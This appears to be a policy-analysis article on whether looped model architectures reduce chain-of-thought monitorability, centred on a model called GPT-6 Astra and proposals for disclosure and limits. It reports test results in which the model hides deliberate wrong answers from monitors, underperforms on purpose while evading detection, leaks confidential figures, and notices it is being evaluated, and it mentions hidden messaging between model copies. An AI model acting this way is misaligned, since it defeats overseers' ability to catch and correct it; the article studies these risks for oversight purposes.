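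This didn't end the argument over precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, replied to Pachocki by considering the case where OpenAI itself goes no further. In 2025, both men and Greenblatt had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues on preserving readable reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that this paper had asked developers to report exactly this kind of change.

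### What a factor of two allows

Pachocki's figure is reassuring if it means what it seems to mean. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary models doubles every three to four years as training budgets grow. Astra came about three and a half years after GPT-4, so a model without loops could have reached twice GPT-4's depth by then.

But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a depth. They also can't tell how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as Sol. Many designs would fit the figure. For example, running a whole stack of layers twice doubles its depth, and so does running a third of the layers four times and the rest once.

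The statement also gives no method of calculation. The two published versions of opaque serial depth give values that differ more than twofold for the same small Gemma model, so the choice of method could matter as much as the factor of two. A figure for a single forward pass would leave out any hidden state that the model passes from one token to the next.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on 3 September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. Some of the tests came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release.

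| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about its chain of thought (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions about its chain of thought (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught, when the model had orders to hide them | nearly 100% | below 11% |

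The first row shows how long people take on competition problems that the model solves half the time in a single forward pass. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. The next two rows show controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request, for example by avoiding certain words. This ability worries overseers because a model that has it might also be able to keep something out of its reasoning text.

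OpenAI also tested Astra without asking it to hide anything. A second model read Astra's chain of thought, its actions or both, and answered questions about what Astra had done. Given only the chain of thought, this monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared longer chains of equal length, but it remained in two of the tests. In those two, a planted change in the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change.

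Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers acknowledged planted hints more often. In one test, though, both models leaked confidential figures, and monitors did better with Astra because it hid them less well.

One result supports the argument that a model still has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and asked it to work on them unnoticed during a programming job. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always detected the extra work. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought, but the first row of the table suggests that the number of such tasks has grown a great deal.

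The decline has continued since. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### Did depth cause the decline?

Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but doubts that looping explains its shorter reasoning. A more capable model gets more right on the first attempt, so it has less backtracking to write down. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but few people would call Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Raschka attributes Astra's abilities mainly to better training methods and data.

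The system card gives this view some support, since most of the gap in monitorability disappeared at equal length. But length depends partly on depth, because a model that can do more steps in one pass needs to write out fewer of them. Raschka's own explanation is partly that better models have more computation available internally, so it doesn't rule out loops as a contributing cause.

Pachocki's fuller account came on 6 September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring, and architecture isn't one of them:

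- Models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of this communication, and it is increasingly hard to keep that supervision away from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

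OpenAI's evidence that architecture was not the cause is strongest for controllability. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause the increase. It does not say the same about Astra's longer time horizon without written reasoning, the effect extra loops would most directly produce. OpenAI also found that the two increases were correlated.

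A later study makes it harder to extend the denial to both reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which Pachocki helped to supervise, appeared on 10 November 2026. It attributes better reasoning without a chain of thought to "some architectural changes" and to lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicts text better after pre-training. It links controllability instead to reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Pachocki may still be right that monitoring would have weakened without any new architecture, but by OpenAI's account, architecture can speed up part of the decline.

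A rough estimate of looping's possible effect treats Astra as simply Sol with every layer run twice. In *Think Fast*, a model needed 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without written reasoning. If a second loop counted as a full set of new layers, Sol's horizon would grow from 3.6 minutes to about 22. If it counted only as the extra parameters implied by Schwethelm and colleagues' scaling result, the horizon would grow to 4.2 minutes. Astra's observed horizon is 30.9 minutes, so something else probably contributed under either assumption. The range of estimates is too wide to tell whether looping was the main cause or a minor one.

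### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct test would compare two models trained on the same data with the same computation, one with loops and one without. Suppose they did equally well when they could write out their reasoning. If the looped model did much better without written reasoning, or wrote less when free to choose how much to write, depth would be a cause. If the two models behaved alike, better pre-training would be the more likely explanation. *SMELT* compares matched pairs of this kind on prediction error and test scores, but not on how easy they are to monitor.

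Redwood Research suggests a version of the test that doesn't need a matched pair. Testers would measure each model's overall ability and its ability without a chain of thought. For overall ability, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The two abilities have risen together in past models, so testers could check whether a model with a new architecture does better without a chain of thought than its overall score predicts. If Astra fit the past trend, that would favour Raschka's view. A result far above the trend would suggest that something had changed, although it could be the training data rather than the architecture.

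Running Astra itself with fewer loops, if it has loops, would be a quicker test, but the result would be harder to interpret. A drop in Astra's abilities would show that it uses its later loops, but not what it would have learned if it had been trained without them.

Any single comparison could also miss an effect that builds slowly. Looping might make little difference in the first generation of models, then let hidden reasoning grow faster in each later generation as developers learn to train looped models. Developers might already depend on the design by the time the difference was clear.

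Evidence from several companies would also help. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If models without loops show the same decline at the same level of ability, Pachocki's three reasons may be enough to explain it.

### Why developers want loops

Kahn describes looping as a way to process each prompt with less computing power, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models. A second loop by itself adds computation, so the savings are indirect. Hashim explains that looping can help a company get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, and a model that does more in each pass may also need to write fewer tokens.

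Training can also become cheaper. The savings estimated in *SMELT* would be worth between $68 million and $180 million on a $1 billion training run, if results from far smaller runs carried over. Developers could give up savings of this size fairly easily if their competitors did too. A company that gave them up alone would be paying for a safety benefit that its rivals could undo, which is why the fear of precedent matters even if Astra's own loops are harmless.

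### Publishing a verified depth figure

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called for companies to work with outside evaluators to report the rough range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

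The evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if a figure was false. The company would publish its method and give each depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with downloadable weights. A statement like Pachocki's would then have a known baseline and method, and someone outside the company would have checked it.

Companies may object that even a rough figure would reveal trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that its proposals would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. A more serious problem is that a low figure could reassure people too much. If several copies of a model shared parts of their attention caches, they could exchange hidden messages while adding little to the measured depth, so the proposal also asks companies to describe how their models communicate.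 Depth is also only one possible cause of Astra's ability to solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing anything down, and Astra would still have that ability if its figure were independently confirmed.

### Reporting monitorability tests

Under the same proposal, companies would publish evidence about monitorability itself and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Reviews would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design made a leading model significantly deeper. In one type of test, testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often a monitor catches the side task. In another, researchers study real cases of a model misbehaving in use and look for the largest reasoning steps it didn't write down.

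Such tests measure what overseers care about, whatever the cause. The Astra system card shows that a company will sometimes publish results that reflect badly on its own product, but also that the results can be incomplete. The AI Security Institute had little time, couldn't finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, so its behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in use.

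A model could also try to distort the measurement. When OpenAI told Astra to make itself less monitorable on a coding test, the monitor caught fewer violations. But Astra seemed unable to make itself more monitorable when told to. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model would need that ability to pass such a review by distorting the measurement.

### Agreeing to limit architectures

Disclosure leaves each company free to build what it likes. Redwood Research goes further by asking companies to publish a policy explaining which architectures they think could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what test results would convince them that such a design could be monitored safely, and how they would weigh performance against monitorability. It also wants them to reveal roughly how much of their research goes into these designs.

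A stricter option is an agreement among developers not to train certain architectures. Its main advantage is that developers can calculate a design's depth, and change the design if necessary, before they spend anything on training. The rule can also be mathematically precise, which leaves less room for argument about whether a company has complied.

Choosing a limit is difficult because ordinary models will eventually exceed any fixed one just by growing. A strict limit could also rule out a design that people can read fairly well, as DiffusionGemma's developers argue theirs is, and it wouldn't affect the causes Pachocki lists. A ban on feedback across tokens would be easier to defend than a ban on loops, because feedback lets the hidden chain grow with every token.

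Developers' positions are less definite than talk of a red line implies. The paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it is a position paper and doesn't bind their employers. Google DeepMind researchers have suggested that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs, but that suggestion doesn't commit the company to avoiding them.

### Committing to an outcome

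A company could instead commit to a result and choose its architecture freely. For instance, it might agree to use a model internally only if testers who try hard to bring out its abilities cannot get it to complete serious sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any tool the company has, including methods that read hidden states. Supporters of looping could accept this if they believe such methods will work, and sceptics would get a test that also covers every other cause of declining monitorability, including controllability and better pre-training.

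OpenAI has made a loose commitment of this kind, without specifying a limit. In the system card, it promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It adds that monitoring needn't rely on the chain of thought and could use a model's internal activations, or confessions that the model is trained to make.

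Astra would pass an outcome commitment based on one test and fail one based on another. In the first, a simulated sabotage test inside OpenAI's own code, Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions. In the second, Astra was told to do badly on programming tasks and hide the fact, and the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring flagged only 2.1% of cases.

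The timing is also worse than for a limit on architecture, because a company learns the test result only after it has paid for the training run, when many people want to release the model. Retraining with a different architecture would be the most expensive remedy, and they could argue instead that the testers had pushed the model unrealistically hard or that a small repair was enough. These tests also cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought to test for, while a readable chain of thought can reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

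Developers could combine the two kinds of commitment by ruling out the designs with the longest hidden chains before training, then testing whatever they build. This would permit a small number of loops and allow for the possibility that an unlooped model is harder to monitor than a looped one.
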